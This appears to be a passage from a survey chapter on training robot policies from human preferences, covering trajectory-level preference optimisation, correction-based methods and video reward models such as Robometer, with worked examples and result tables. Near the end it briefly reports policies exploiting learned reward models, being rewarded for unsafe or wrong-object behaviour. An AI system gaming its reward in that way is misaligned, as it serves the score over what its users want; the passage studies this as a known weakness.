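Most of the robots described so far had to learn each new task from scratch, even when a reward model carried over. A vision-language-action model starts with useful behaviour. *$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the robotics company Physical Intelligence pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on a variety of robots. Such a policy can serve as the base distribution in the reweighting formula, so preferences only have to adjust the probabilities of motions it can already produce.

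Engineers usually adapt general robot policies to a new task with hundreds of expert demonstrations. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık argues that ordinary users can't easily provide these. Choosing between two attempts is easier for them, although each choice carries much less information than a demonstration.

The pre-trained model is a prior over actions. It becomes a preference prior if fine-tuning it on preferences about some tasks also improves its behaviour on tasks with no preference data.

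### Direct preference optimisation for trajectories

The reweighting formula turns a score into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards for language models, and the same steps work for a robot. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the policy before tuning, which is the base distribution, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training. Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the score gives

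$$r(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores. If both attempts start from the same state with the same instruction, they have the same $Z$, so it cancels.

The probability of a whole trajectory still includes the physics:

$$\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

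Nobody knows the factors $p$ exactly for a real arm touching a real cup. But they describe the world, not the policy, so they are the same for $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Dividing one by the other removes them all:

$$L(\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If a person prefers attempt A to attempt B, the loss is

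$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[L(A) - L(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training needs no reward model, and the robot doesn't have to move during an update. The derivation is exact only if the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise, the reweighted distribution would also give extra weight to lucky outcomes, which no policy can control.

Suppose two attempts at picking up a cup start from the same position and last two steps each. In A, the arm reaches slowly and then grips the handle. In B, it reaches quickly and then grips the rim. The untuned policy gives each of these four actions a probability of 0.5. Both sums are zero, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

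The person chooses A. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the update pushes up the log-probability of each action in A with a strength of $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$, and pushes down each action in B just as hard. A gradient step of size 2 on the log-odds of each choice gives:

| Attempt | First action | Second action | Sum of log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.22 + 0.12 = 0.34 |
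| B | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.44 | −0.28 − 0.13 = −0.41 |

The difference is now 0.75, the predicted chance is 0.59 and the loss is 0.52. The first action changed most because that choice came at the same position in both attempts, so raising the probability of one option also lowered that of the other.

The example also shows two weaknesses. Training makes every action in the better attempt more likely, including any mistakes. Also, sums of −9.25 and −10 would give the same loss as 0.34 and −0.41, even though the policy would be far less likely than before to repeat either attempt.

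### GRAPE: comparisons made by a program

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this loss to OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights. OpenVLA outputs actions as tokens, much as a language model outputs words, so the probability of each action is easy to compute.

In GRAPE, the robot made five attempts at each task, and a program ranked them and paired the best with the worst. The program's score combined task success, the policy's own log-probability for the attempt, and penalties for things like collisions or distance from the target. GPT-4o wrote the cost functions for these penalties. On a real Franka arm, 75 attempts at 15 tasks yielded 30 trajectories for training. Amin and colleagues describe GRAPE as using human preferences, but no person compared any of these attempts.

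The table gives success rates on the real arm. All three policies were first trained to copy the same demonstrations. The middle column shows the policy then trained with a version of direct preference optimisation that compares single steps instead of whole attempts.

| Test | Demonstrations only | Step by step | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| New backgrounds or distracting objects | 35% | 43% | 55% |
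| Unfamiliar objects | 25% | 38% | 53% |
| Other actions | 24% | 30% | 36% |
| Reworded instructions | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Telling left from right | 20% | 33% | 47% |

Five of the seven "other actions" tasks involved pressing buttons or knocking things over, and the preference data also included three button tasks and two knocking tasks. Only the other two, which involved folding towels, tested an unseen kind of task. On those, GRAPE succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and the step-by-step version in 3 of 20, a difference too small to mean much.

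Results were similar on a simulated WidowX arm, where success rose from 28% to 43% on familiar tasks and from 33% to 41% with unfamiliar objects. Across all the simulated tests, the average rose from 29.5% to 43.1%. When Zhang and colleagues paired a random success with a random failure, the average reached 34.6%, so success labels alone account for about 5 points of the 14-point gain.

The source of the rest is less clear. Removing the cost term lowered the average to 36.8%. This drop of six percentage points is surprising because, by the paper's formula, the term normally lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.01, while a success adds 2 to the score. The term could therefore only change the ranking of attempts whose scores were otherwise almost equal.

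Costs can also reflect goals other than task success. In a real-world safety test, the arm hit something in 53% of attempts before tuning, 39% after tuning for task completion, and 30% after tuning with more emphasis on avoiding collisions. A user can prioritise a quality such as avoiding collisions this way, but only if a program can measure it.

### Learning from the moment a person takes over

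A real robot can't easily return to the exact state before a mistake, which makes it hard to collect two attempts from the same start. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled individual actions as good or bad instead of comparing pairs of attempts. A person watches the robot and takes over with a hand controller when it gets into trouble. The ten actions before the takeover count as bad, and the rest of the attempt, including the correction, counts as good.

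The method, HAPO, adapts a loss from language models that works with such labels. For an action with log-ratio $\rho = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, training tries to raise

$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(\rho - z) \;\text{ if the action was good,} \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(z - \rho) \;\text{ if it was bad,}$$

where $z$ is the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the reference. If $\rho$ is 1 and $z$ is 0.2, a good action scores 0.69 and a bad one 0.31, before the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Training can raise the bad action's score by making it less likely.

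A loss over action tokens makes no distinction between a wrong token that moves the gripper 1 mm too far and one that moves it 10 cm too far. To correct for this, HAPO converts the tokens back into movements. It then gives more weight to good actions that are far from the policy's prediction and to bad actions that are close to it.

HAPO raised OpenVLA's average success on four simulated tasks from 40.5% to 48%, using 50 trajectories with human corrections per task. Training with GRAPE's loss on the same kind of data gave 41.5%, and plain imitation of the corrected attempts gave 39%. HAPO also improved π0-FAST, a newer model that outputs several actions at once, raising its success on two simulated tasks by 8 and 10 points.

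On a real arm that had to fit a square piece over a stick, Xia and colleagues used 20 corrected attempts and tested each policy 20 times per setting:

| Setting | Before tuning | GRAPE's loss | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Stick in new positions | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| New tablecloth | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Stick in a new colour | 25% | 45% | 55% |

The task is the same in every row. In the matching simulated tests, the researchers also collected corrections in the changed scenes, so those scenes weren't new to the policy. Success in the changed scenes rose from 21% to 28%. On the original versions of the tasks, it rose from 39% to 45%, while imitating the corrections lowered it to 31%. The penalty for moving away from the reference probably helped the policy keep its existing skills.

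### Policies that turn noise into actions

Many newer robot models use diffusion or flow matching instead of choosing among tokens. These policies start with random numbers and change them step by step into a smooth sequence of movements, called an action chunk. Calculating the probability of the finished chunk would require tracking how every step squeezed or spread out the surrounding possibilities, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Without that probability, the log-ratio in the loss can't be calculated.

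The usual answer is to use the policy's training error instead. To train a flow policy, one mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$, and the network predicts the direction from the noise to the chunk:

$$\ell_\theta(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(a_t, t \mid s) - (a - \epsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

A small error suggests that the policy would readily produce this chunk. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, therefore replace $\beta$ times the log-ratio with

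$$\hat r = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_\theta)$$

This makes the loss easy to compute but also easy to cheat. Take $\beta = 10$ and a reference error of 0.5 on both the preferred and the rejected chunk:

| | Error on preferred chunk | Error on rejected chunk | Values of $\hat r$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful change | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 and −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harmful change | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.5 and −3.0 | 1.5 |

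The two changes give the same loss, but the second makes the policy worse at producing the chunk people preferred. This happened in training with plain direct preference optimisation. The value of $\hat r$ for the preferred actions fell to around −100, and the robot succeeded in only 13% of attempts.

Wu and colleagues add a penalty that is smallest when $\hat r$ is zero and grows in both directions:

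$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r) + \log\sigma(-\hat r)\big]$$

In the example, the penalties for the two chunks add up to 1.54 after the useful change and 2.50 after the harmful one, so training now favours the useful change. A third term makes the policy imitate the preferred chunk directly.

The comparisons come from a human operator's corrections. When the operator sees a mistake coming, the robot rewinds to a point before it. A headset shows the operator the earlier camera image so that they can put the objects back where they were, and they then demonstrate the right movement. This gives a good and a bad trajectory from the same start. Because the two soon diverge, a program draws a smooth path from each later state on the bad trajectory back to the good one and uses that path as the preferred action. Many of the training pairs are therefore partly synthetic.

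Wu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed Dobot robot with two base policies from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5 (π0 here is a model, not the base distribution). The four tasks were packing cosmetics, capping a pen, plugging in a USB connector and packing a pencil case. After three rounds of corrections, the average success rate was 95.5% with π0 and 96.5% with π0.5.

One test put the objects in places that the original demonstrations had not covered, but no test used an unseen task. After one round on the cosmetics task, the full method succeeded in 91% of the attempts with objects in new places, compared with 75% for imitating the good actions alone. In familiar places, the rates were closer, at 94% and 90%. In *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), the same method is one stage of a larger system for training robots.

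Preference tuning has so far seen limited use with diffusion policies for robot manipulation, especially for soft objects such as cloth, according to *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026).

### Steering without retraining

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the need for the missing probabilities, by leaving the policy unchanged and applying a learned score while the policy produces an action. The score comes from a preference model $F$ trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each comparison pairs ten steps of a person's correction with ten steps that the policy would have taken from the same starting state, and the person's steps are always labelled as preferred.

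At each stage of generation, the method estimates the finished action $\hat a$ and moves it in the direction that raises the score:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,\big(v_\theta(s, a_t, t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{\hat a} F(s, \hat a)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of a stage and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot behaves exactly as before.

The base policy was π0.5, adapted to each task with 50 demonstrations. Adding 50 episodes of human corrections per task raised a Franka arm's success rate at inserting four kinds of plug from 69% to 90.5%, measured over 200 trials. Ten episodes raised it to 78.5%. Each task had its own preference model, so this experiment doesn't test a prior on a new task.

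The steering relied heavily on two extra penalties, one on very steep scores and one on any steering near expert demonstrations. With both removed, it was too unstable to run at the same strength. When Tang and colleagues reduced the strength until the robot was stable, success was back at 69%. With weaker steering, success was 81% with only the penalty near demonstrations and 74.5% with only the penalty on steep scores.

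A simpler method did slightly better, at 92%. The policy generated five candidate chunks, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. This is a rough version of the reweighting formula and has the same limit, because a good motion that the policy rarely produces will rarely be among the five.

Because the person's movements are always labelled as preferred, the preference model might learn to recognise human hand movements instead of good ones. Tang and colleagues suspect this is why success dropped to 77% when the network could use patterns across the ten steps. Randomly reversing the labels lowered success to 63.5%, below that of the untuned policy, so their order did matter.

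*VLA-ATTC* (2026) also trains a network to compare possible actions, but uses no human labels. It disrupts a flow policy's generation process to produce worse actions and automatically labels them as worse.

### How much the human judgements added

A person who corrects a robot judges that it was going wrong and demonstrates what it should do instead. Imitation uses only the demonstration, so comparing imitation with a preference method gives an idea of what the judgement adds.

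| Study | Imitating the corrections | Preference method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 39.0% | 48.0% | 9.0 points |
| Tang and colleagues, four plugs | 84.5% | 90.5% | 6.0 points |
| Wu and colleagues, π0.5, four tasks | 90.3% | 96.5% | 6.3 points |

The differences are fairly consistent, but they also reflect other parts of each method, such as penalties for moving away from the original policy. The demonstrations alone helped more in some studies than in others. For the plugs, imitation gave 15.5 of the 21.5 points gained over the untuned policy. On Xia and colleagues' real arm, imitation left success at 65% in the original setting, while HAPO raised it to 85%.

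Only GRAPE tested whole tasks that may have been new, and a program made its comparisons. The studies with human input tested the robot on the tasks where people had corrected it. All four studies used the same robot for tuning and testing. They therefore provide little evidence that human preferences learned on one task improve a general policy on another, even though the base policy had learned from many robots.

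### Learning from success and time instead

Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ uses no comparisons at all. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large number. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the number of steps left until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 40. The robot has gained 10 steps on the forecast, which is called the advantage of what it did.

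Each action gets a text label, which is positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the data with these labels as an extra input, and engineers give it the positive label when they want good behaviour. By Bayes' rule, giving it that label multiplies the probability of each action by the chance that the action would get a positive label, much as SkiP's classifier weighted its skills. The method also works for flow policies because it doesn't require calculating an action's probability.

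The robot folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso, all much longer tasks than plugging in a connector. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. Practice on the boxes took two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections.

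The labels still depend on people's judgements. Raters assessed each attempt on several measures of quality, and Amin and colleagues combined these into one success label. A stricter definition of success can also cover style. When a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, the robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations.

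That works if somebody can say in advance what matters. A person comparing two successful attempts can also pick the better one when they can't state the rule they are using, or when the better one is slower. With the $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ reward, the faster of two successes always gets the higher total, even if the robot swung a full cup past a laptop.

*FlowPRO* includes the closest thing to a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues also trained the same two base policies on the same corrections using the labelling method from $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$. Their preference loss did better on all four tasks with both bases, by 2 to 7 points. With π0.5 as the base, it was also 2 to 6 seconds faster. But they used their own version of the $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ method, without Physical Intelligence's pre-training or its hundreds of practice attempts per round. The comparison shows that the preference loss made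 better use of the same corrections, but not that preferences beat success labels.

Tang and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They steered the same frozen policy with a value function trained on 50 failures and 50 successful demonstrations, and the policy reached 76% success, compared with 90.5% when steered by the preference model. However, the preference model also learned from 50 episodes of human corrections. Both studies measured success, and neither asked people to choose between two successful attempts, so neither shows how much preferences would improve the way a robot does a job it can already finish.

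## 2025 to 2026: reward models trained on comparisons from many robots

A general robot policy can attempt many tasks, and improving it by reinforcement learning requires a way to score each one. By 2025, researchers were training reward models that take a video and a written instruction as input, so one model can score many tasks and robots.

The model scores a video against the instruction. A video of an arm closing a drawer should get a high score for "close the drawer" and a low one for "open the window".

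### VLP: comparisons that depend on the instruction

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model on 45 simulated Meta-World tasks and tested it on the other five. The model starts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Further layers combine the video with the instruction and output one score for the whole video. The Bradley-Terry model then converts two videos' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

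No person compared any videos. A scripted policy for each task produced expert attempts and medium ones that stopped after half the stages, while random commands produced bad ones. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, wrote several versions of each instruction. Liu and colleagues then built three kinds of comparison:

| Instruction | Video 1 | Video 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | Expert opens the drawer | Arm grasps the handle and stops | Video 1 |
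| Close the window | Expert opens the drawer | Arm grasps the handle and stops | Tie |
| Open the drawer | Arm moves at random near the drawer | Expert closes the window | Video 1 |

The third label is odd as a judgement of behaviour because it ranks random movement above an expert's. It teaches the model to connect the instruction with the video. But Meta-World tasks have different objects, so the model may learn only to check whether a drawer is in view.

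On the five unseen tasks, VLP's labels agreed with scripted ones 97.4% of the time. Policies trained on its labels also did slightly better than policies trained on scripted labels, with three different learning methods:

| Learning method | Scripted labels | VLP labels |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| IPL | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| CPL | 78.0% | 83.8% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's reward doesn't always measure the task well, and that some of VLP's labels were therefore better than the script's where the two differed. The evidence is thin. For pressing a button, only about 7 of the 100 labels differed, yet success with P-IQL rose from 73% to 90%. Either those few labels had a large effect or five random seeds were too few to give a stable result.

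The test tasks were also close to the training tasks. They included closing a drawer and opening a window, and the training set included opening a drawer and closing a window. VLP therefore shows that synthetic comparisons can transfer to related tasks, but it doesn't test transfer to another robot, because every task used the same simulated arm.

The labels were 97.0% accurate whether the instruction gave the right or wrong colour for an object. This apparent robustness may be a weakness. Ignoring colour does no harm if there is only one drawer, but if there were a red drawer and a blue one, a model that ignored colour would reward the robot for opening either.

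### RoboReward: a progress score from 1 to 5

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) moved to videos of real robots and replaced comparisons with scores. Its model takes a video of a whole attempt and rates the progress from 1 to 5.

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from the successful ones. If a video shows a robot putting an apple in a bowl, they can change the instruction to "put the apple on the plate". They can also end the video before the apple reaches the bowl to create an example of partial progress. The training set has 45,000 episodes. People checked the labels only for the 2,831 test episodes, which cover 14 embodiments.

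In a simulated test, reward models with smaller errors on held-out attempts led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is more encouraging than the result of Tien and colleagues, who found that accurate reward models could still produce useless policies. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, which probably kept the robot closer to the behaviour in the reward model's training data.

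### Robometer's million trajectories

Progress labels are easy to make for a successful attempt. The label is 0.5 halfway through the video and 1 at the end. This rule doesn't work for a failed attempt, because the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and pick it up again. The reward model *Robometer* learns from failures by comparing two videos directly, so failed attempts don't need progress labels.

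Its training set, RBM-1M, covers 21 robot embodiments:

| Kind of data | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly successful robot demonstrations | 846,139 | 80% |
| Successful and failed robot attempts | 140,299 | 13% |
| Robots and people doing matching tasks | 35,902 | 3% |
| People only | 37,030 | 3% |

The total of 1,059,370 trajectories is larger than the number of separate recordings because it can include several camera views of one attempt, and because about 217,000 of the trajectories came from dividing some 34,000 long recordings into shorter skills. Almost three-quarters of the trajectories in the second row are simulated.

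Some of the success and failure labels came from other models. In the SOAR dataset, a vision-language model proposed the tasks and judged the results. Robometer used another model to look for wrong labels and impossible tasks, and discarded 45% of the data.

### Three losses on one network

Robometer is built on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights. It reads the instruction and then eight frames from each of two videos. The number of frames is always the same, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

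The developers add a learned marker after each frame of the first video and another at the end of the input. At each marker, the network produces a list of numbers, which small output networks turn into predictions. A frame's marker has access only to the instruction and the frames up to that point, so the model can score an attempt while it is still going on. The final marker has access to both videos. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

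$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The preference loss is the usual $-\log P$ of the better video, with $P$ taken from the final marker.

The progress loss applies to each frame of the first video. In a successful attempt, frame $t$ of $T$ has a target of $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The model assigns a probability to each of ten intervals between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of their midpoints, weighted by probability. This lets the model represent uncertainty between, for example, 0.2 and 0.8 during training.

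The success loss trains the model to predict, at each frame, whether the task is finished. Robot operators often stop recording late, so the developers watched ten recordings from each dataset and estimated when the task had ended. They also left out frames close to completion, where the right answer is unclear.

If the instruction is "put the cup in the box" and the first video shows a success and the second a failure, all three losses apply. If the failure comes first, its progress is unknown, so the model learns only that the second video is better. This comparison lets the model learn from unlabelled failures.

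### Three ways to make a comparison

The simplest comparison pairs a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Usually one attempt succeeded and the other failed, but some datasets also score partial completion, in which case the attempt with the higher score counts as better.

Another kind of comparison pairs a video of the instructed task with a video of a different task. If the instruction is "put the cup in the box", a video of that task is preferred to one of a robot folding a towel, and every frame of the towel video has a progress target of 0. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, because the model could otherwise learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the task.

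The last kind pairs a successful video with a failure made by rewinding it. The original shows the cup going into the box. The altered version might play to the end and then backwards until the cup is halfway out, so its progress target rises to 1 and then falls.

Rewound videos imitate most real accidents poorly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a dropped object also moves forwards in time. A rewound video might show a gripper smoothly lifting a cup out of a box, whereas a dropped cup falls. The model could therefore learn to detect backward playback instead of lost progress.

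Even so, rewinding helped more than either of the other two kinds. The developers measured this with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order and divides by the number of pairs. If a model ranks three attempts and gets two of the three pairs right, it scores 0.33. The table gives results on videos from new scenes, along with the average difference in final score between successes and failures:

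| Training | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels without comparisons | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full method without better-against-worse pairs | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Full method without wrong-task pairs | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Full method without rewound videos | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the preference loss helps. Adding comparisons raised tau by 0.23, even though every comparison came from successful videos. Including failed attempts raised it by another 0.10.

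A simulated test gave the same order, with tau rising from 0.63 to 0.74 and then to 0.92. But the developers made the failures for both training and testing by adding random noise to successful demonstrations, so the 0.92 may partly reflect the model learning to recognise that noise.

### Gains over earlier reward models

*Robometer* reports an average gain of 14% in rank correlation over earlier reward models, and a relative gain of 32% in telling successful attempts from suboptimal ones. The 32% is based on a tau of 0.66 for its own model and 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. The paper's table has 0.64 instead of 0.66, which would make the gain 28%.

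The 14% appears to describe how steadily the score rises during a successful video. The correlation that measures this was 0.94 for Robometer and 0.88 for RoboReward on new scenes. It is the less useful of the two measures because a model that only counted frames would get a perfect result.

Much of the improvement in tau comes from more data. Robometer reached a tau of 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so the method accounts for about 0.05 of the gain over RoboReward and the larger dataset for about 0.09.

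### Test robots that were absent from training

The main test set came from three universities and covered five kinds of robot arm as well as human hands. The paper gives the set's size as 976 trajectories in one place and 571 in another. It states that three of the six embodiments were absent from training but names only two, the SO-101 and Trossen arms. The third is probably the Koch arm, which doesn't appear in the list of training data.

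The next table separates familiar robots from new ones. The last two columns show how often the model chose the correct video of two.

| Test data | Robot in training? | Kendall's tau | Better or worse attempt | Right or wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, first laboratory | Yes | 0.63 | 75% | 100% |
| Franka, second laboratory | Yes | 0.57 | 85% | 98% |
| xArm | Yes | 0.75 | 89% | 98% |
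| Koch, two arms | Apparently not | 0.48 | 79% | 90% |
| Trossen, two arms | No | 0.57 | 76% | 99% |
| SO-101 | No | 0.87 | 90% | 100% |

The average tau is 0.65 for the familiar robots and 0.64 for the new ones, so there is no sign that the model does worse on new robots. The comparison is rough because each robot had different tasks, and some had few trajectories (27 for the Trossen). It is still better evidence of transfer between robots than PrefO2O or RAPL provided, because the test used videos of real robots and the model needed no adjustment for each one.

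However, the three new robots were similar to the old ones, since all are arms with simple grippers. The test included no five-fingered robot hand, so it doesn't show whether Robometer could judge the kind of motion that Ding and colleagues studied.

### Using the scores to train robots

Robometer also uses its scores to improve robot policies in three quite different ways, and reports success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as those of the best alternative.

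In the first, a Franka arm learned by practising. The algorithm left a π0 policy unchanged and learned which random numbers to start it from. Robometer supplied the reward and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

| Task | Before practice | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
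| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. The overall figure of 2.5 times averages the ratios for the two tasks, about 1.5 on the first and 3.5 on the second. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference on the bowl task could be partly due to chance.

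The second use was learning from a fixed mixture of good and clumsy demonstrations on an SO-101 arm. Success averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative on two tasks. The third was searching a large set of unlabelled recordings from a Trossen robot for useful examples, then fine-tuning π0.5 on them. This produced the 4.5-times figure, again on two tasks. Robometer's training data included neither robot, so its scores were useful for learning on a new robot as well as for ranking videos of it.

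Robometer did less well in a later test by another group. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used it to select training data for a two-armed robot that had to nudge a particular book out of a shelf, grasp it and put it on a table. Some demonstrations moved other books first. Robometer scored efficient and wasteful stretches of movement similarly, and the policy trained on the selected data performed poorly.

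### General models catch up without robot training

Memmel and colleagues investigated whether a reward model needs any robot data. Asking a general model for a score is risky because it tends to judge the robot as if it had followed the instruction. When they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it that the robot was unfolding one, the model wrote a short program that rewarded any change between frames.

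Their method, D&A, separates describing the video from judging it:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in the scene, using the video and the instruction.
2. The model describes what happens in the video. It gets the list of objects but not the instruction.
3. The model gets the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment from 0 to 1.

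On Robometer's own test set, D&A reached a tau of 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra, while Robometer reached 0.64. So by November 2026, general models with a suitable procedure could beat a specialist model trained on a million robot trajectories. The general models are slower and cost more to run, which matters when a robot needs thousands of scores.

D&A also differs from Robometer in its standard of good behaviour, which comes from a success criterion that the general model writes rather than from the comparisons. The final score depends entirely on a written description, so details that are hard to put into words can be lost. Memmel and colleagues give exact distances as an example. The slight crossing of two fingers might be another.

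### Completing a task and doing it well

Like success labels, comparisons between successes and failures don't capture how a robot did the job. If one robot lowers a cup gently into a box and another drops it in without breaking it, both attempts count as successes. Wrong-task and rewound comparisons can't distinguish them either, because both robots did the right task and neither undid it.

The main limit of making comparisons at this scale is that the labels come almost entirely from outcomes, instructions and the direction of time. A model trained on them learns what completes a task, but it learns how people want the task done only where that affects completion. By contrast, Ding and colleagues had human judgements of style, but for only one hand design.

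A user can state some preferences in the instruction. For example, one of Robometer's test tasks was to move a computer mouse while avoiding another object. But this only works for preferences the user thinks to mention, and only if the model has learned what counts as following them.

Reward models of this kind can favour behaviour that people reject. Liang and colleagues describe real-robot tests by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models over-rewarded unsafe behaviour and behaviour that only looked like the task. In another study, CriticHack, training a policy against a fixed reward model raised both the policy's success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object. Accidental features still mislead large reward models, as they did smaller ones.

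Liang and colleagues also tested 27 ways of scoring robot videos on 1,117 recordings of real robots. They looked for cases where apparent progress differs from actual progress, such as when an arm moves without achieving anything, or an object reaches the right place and then falls. The best models' final scores were good enough to choose between whole attempts, but their moment-by-moment scores followed the passage of time more closely than the state of the task. No model gave a warning when the camera view it needed was missing.

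These scores are therefore safer to use for choosing the best of several attempts than for reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that the model scores too highly.

### Human judgements from RoboArena

*RoboArena* (2025) collected 612 human comparisons of seven general robot policies, run on real robots at seven universities. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. The comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than the usual tests in one laboratory, with accuracy measured against an exhaustive evaluation of every policy on every task.

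Robometer's training data already includes 12,379 trajectories from this project, about 1% of the total. But Robometer builds its comparisons from the evaluators' scores for partial completion and doesn't use the evaluators' choices of the better policy. If one arm got halfway through a task smoothly and another got halfway while knocking things over, their scores would be equal, and the comparison wouldn't show which one the evaluator preferred.

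Those choices could teach a model how people want a job done. The most useful pairs would be those where both attempts got the same completion score but the evaluator still preferred one, since the preference must then be about something other than completion.

There may not be many such pairs yet. The great majority of attempts in the data Robometer used were failures, so two complete successes at the same task would be rare. All the attempts used the same type of Franka arm. Evaluators may choose the better policy mainly by which one got further, unless they are asked about style separately.

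### When the wording changes the reward

Specifying the task in language creates another problem. A video should get the same score for "put the cup in the box" and "place the cup inside the box", because they mean the same thing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, found that vision-language models often give the same video different scores when the instruction is paraphrased.

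Their benchmark has 2,390 trajectories from real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases, about nine for each trajectory. Some paraphrases replace words, some change the grammar, and others switch between describing the action and describing the goal. A paraphrase could change a model's verdict on the same video from failure to success. Scores varied more when the wording was further from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more stable.

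Such changes can affect what a robot learns. In Robometer's practice experiments, an attempt ended as a success when the predicted probability of success passed 0.6. If a paraphrase raised that probability from 0.55 to 0.65 during an unfinished attempt, the attempt would be counted as a success.

Jeung and colleagues reported that reward models trained on robot trajectories were substantially more stable than general models, but stable models are not necessarily more accurate. On Memmel and colleagues' own benchmark, which has ten paraphrases of every instruction, D&A with Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small general model, scored 0.67 at ranking attempts, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward.

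*reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models for language models to give similar scores to paraphrases, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy from rewording on one part of its tests. A robot's reward model could be trained in the same way, using several wordings of each instruction.

The paraphrases would need checking, because small changes in wording can also express a preference. A model that learned to treat "put the cup down" and "put the cup down gently" as equivalent would be stable but would ignore part of what the user asked for, as VLP may have done with colour. Training could include such pairs as contrasts, with videos of a gentle and a rough placement, but someone would first have to judge which was gentle.

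## 2026: separate preferences for speed, care and other qualities

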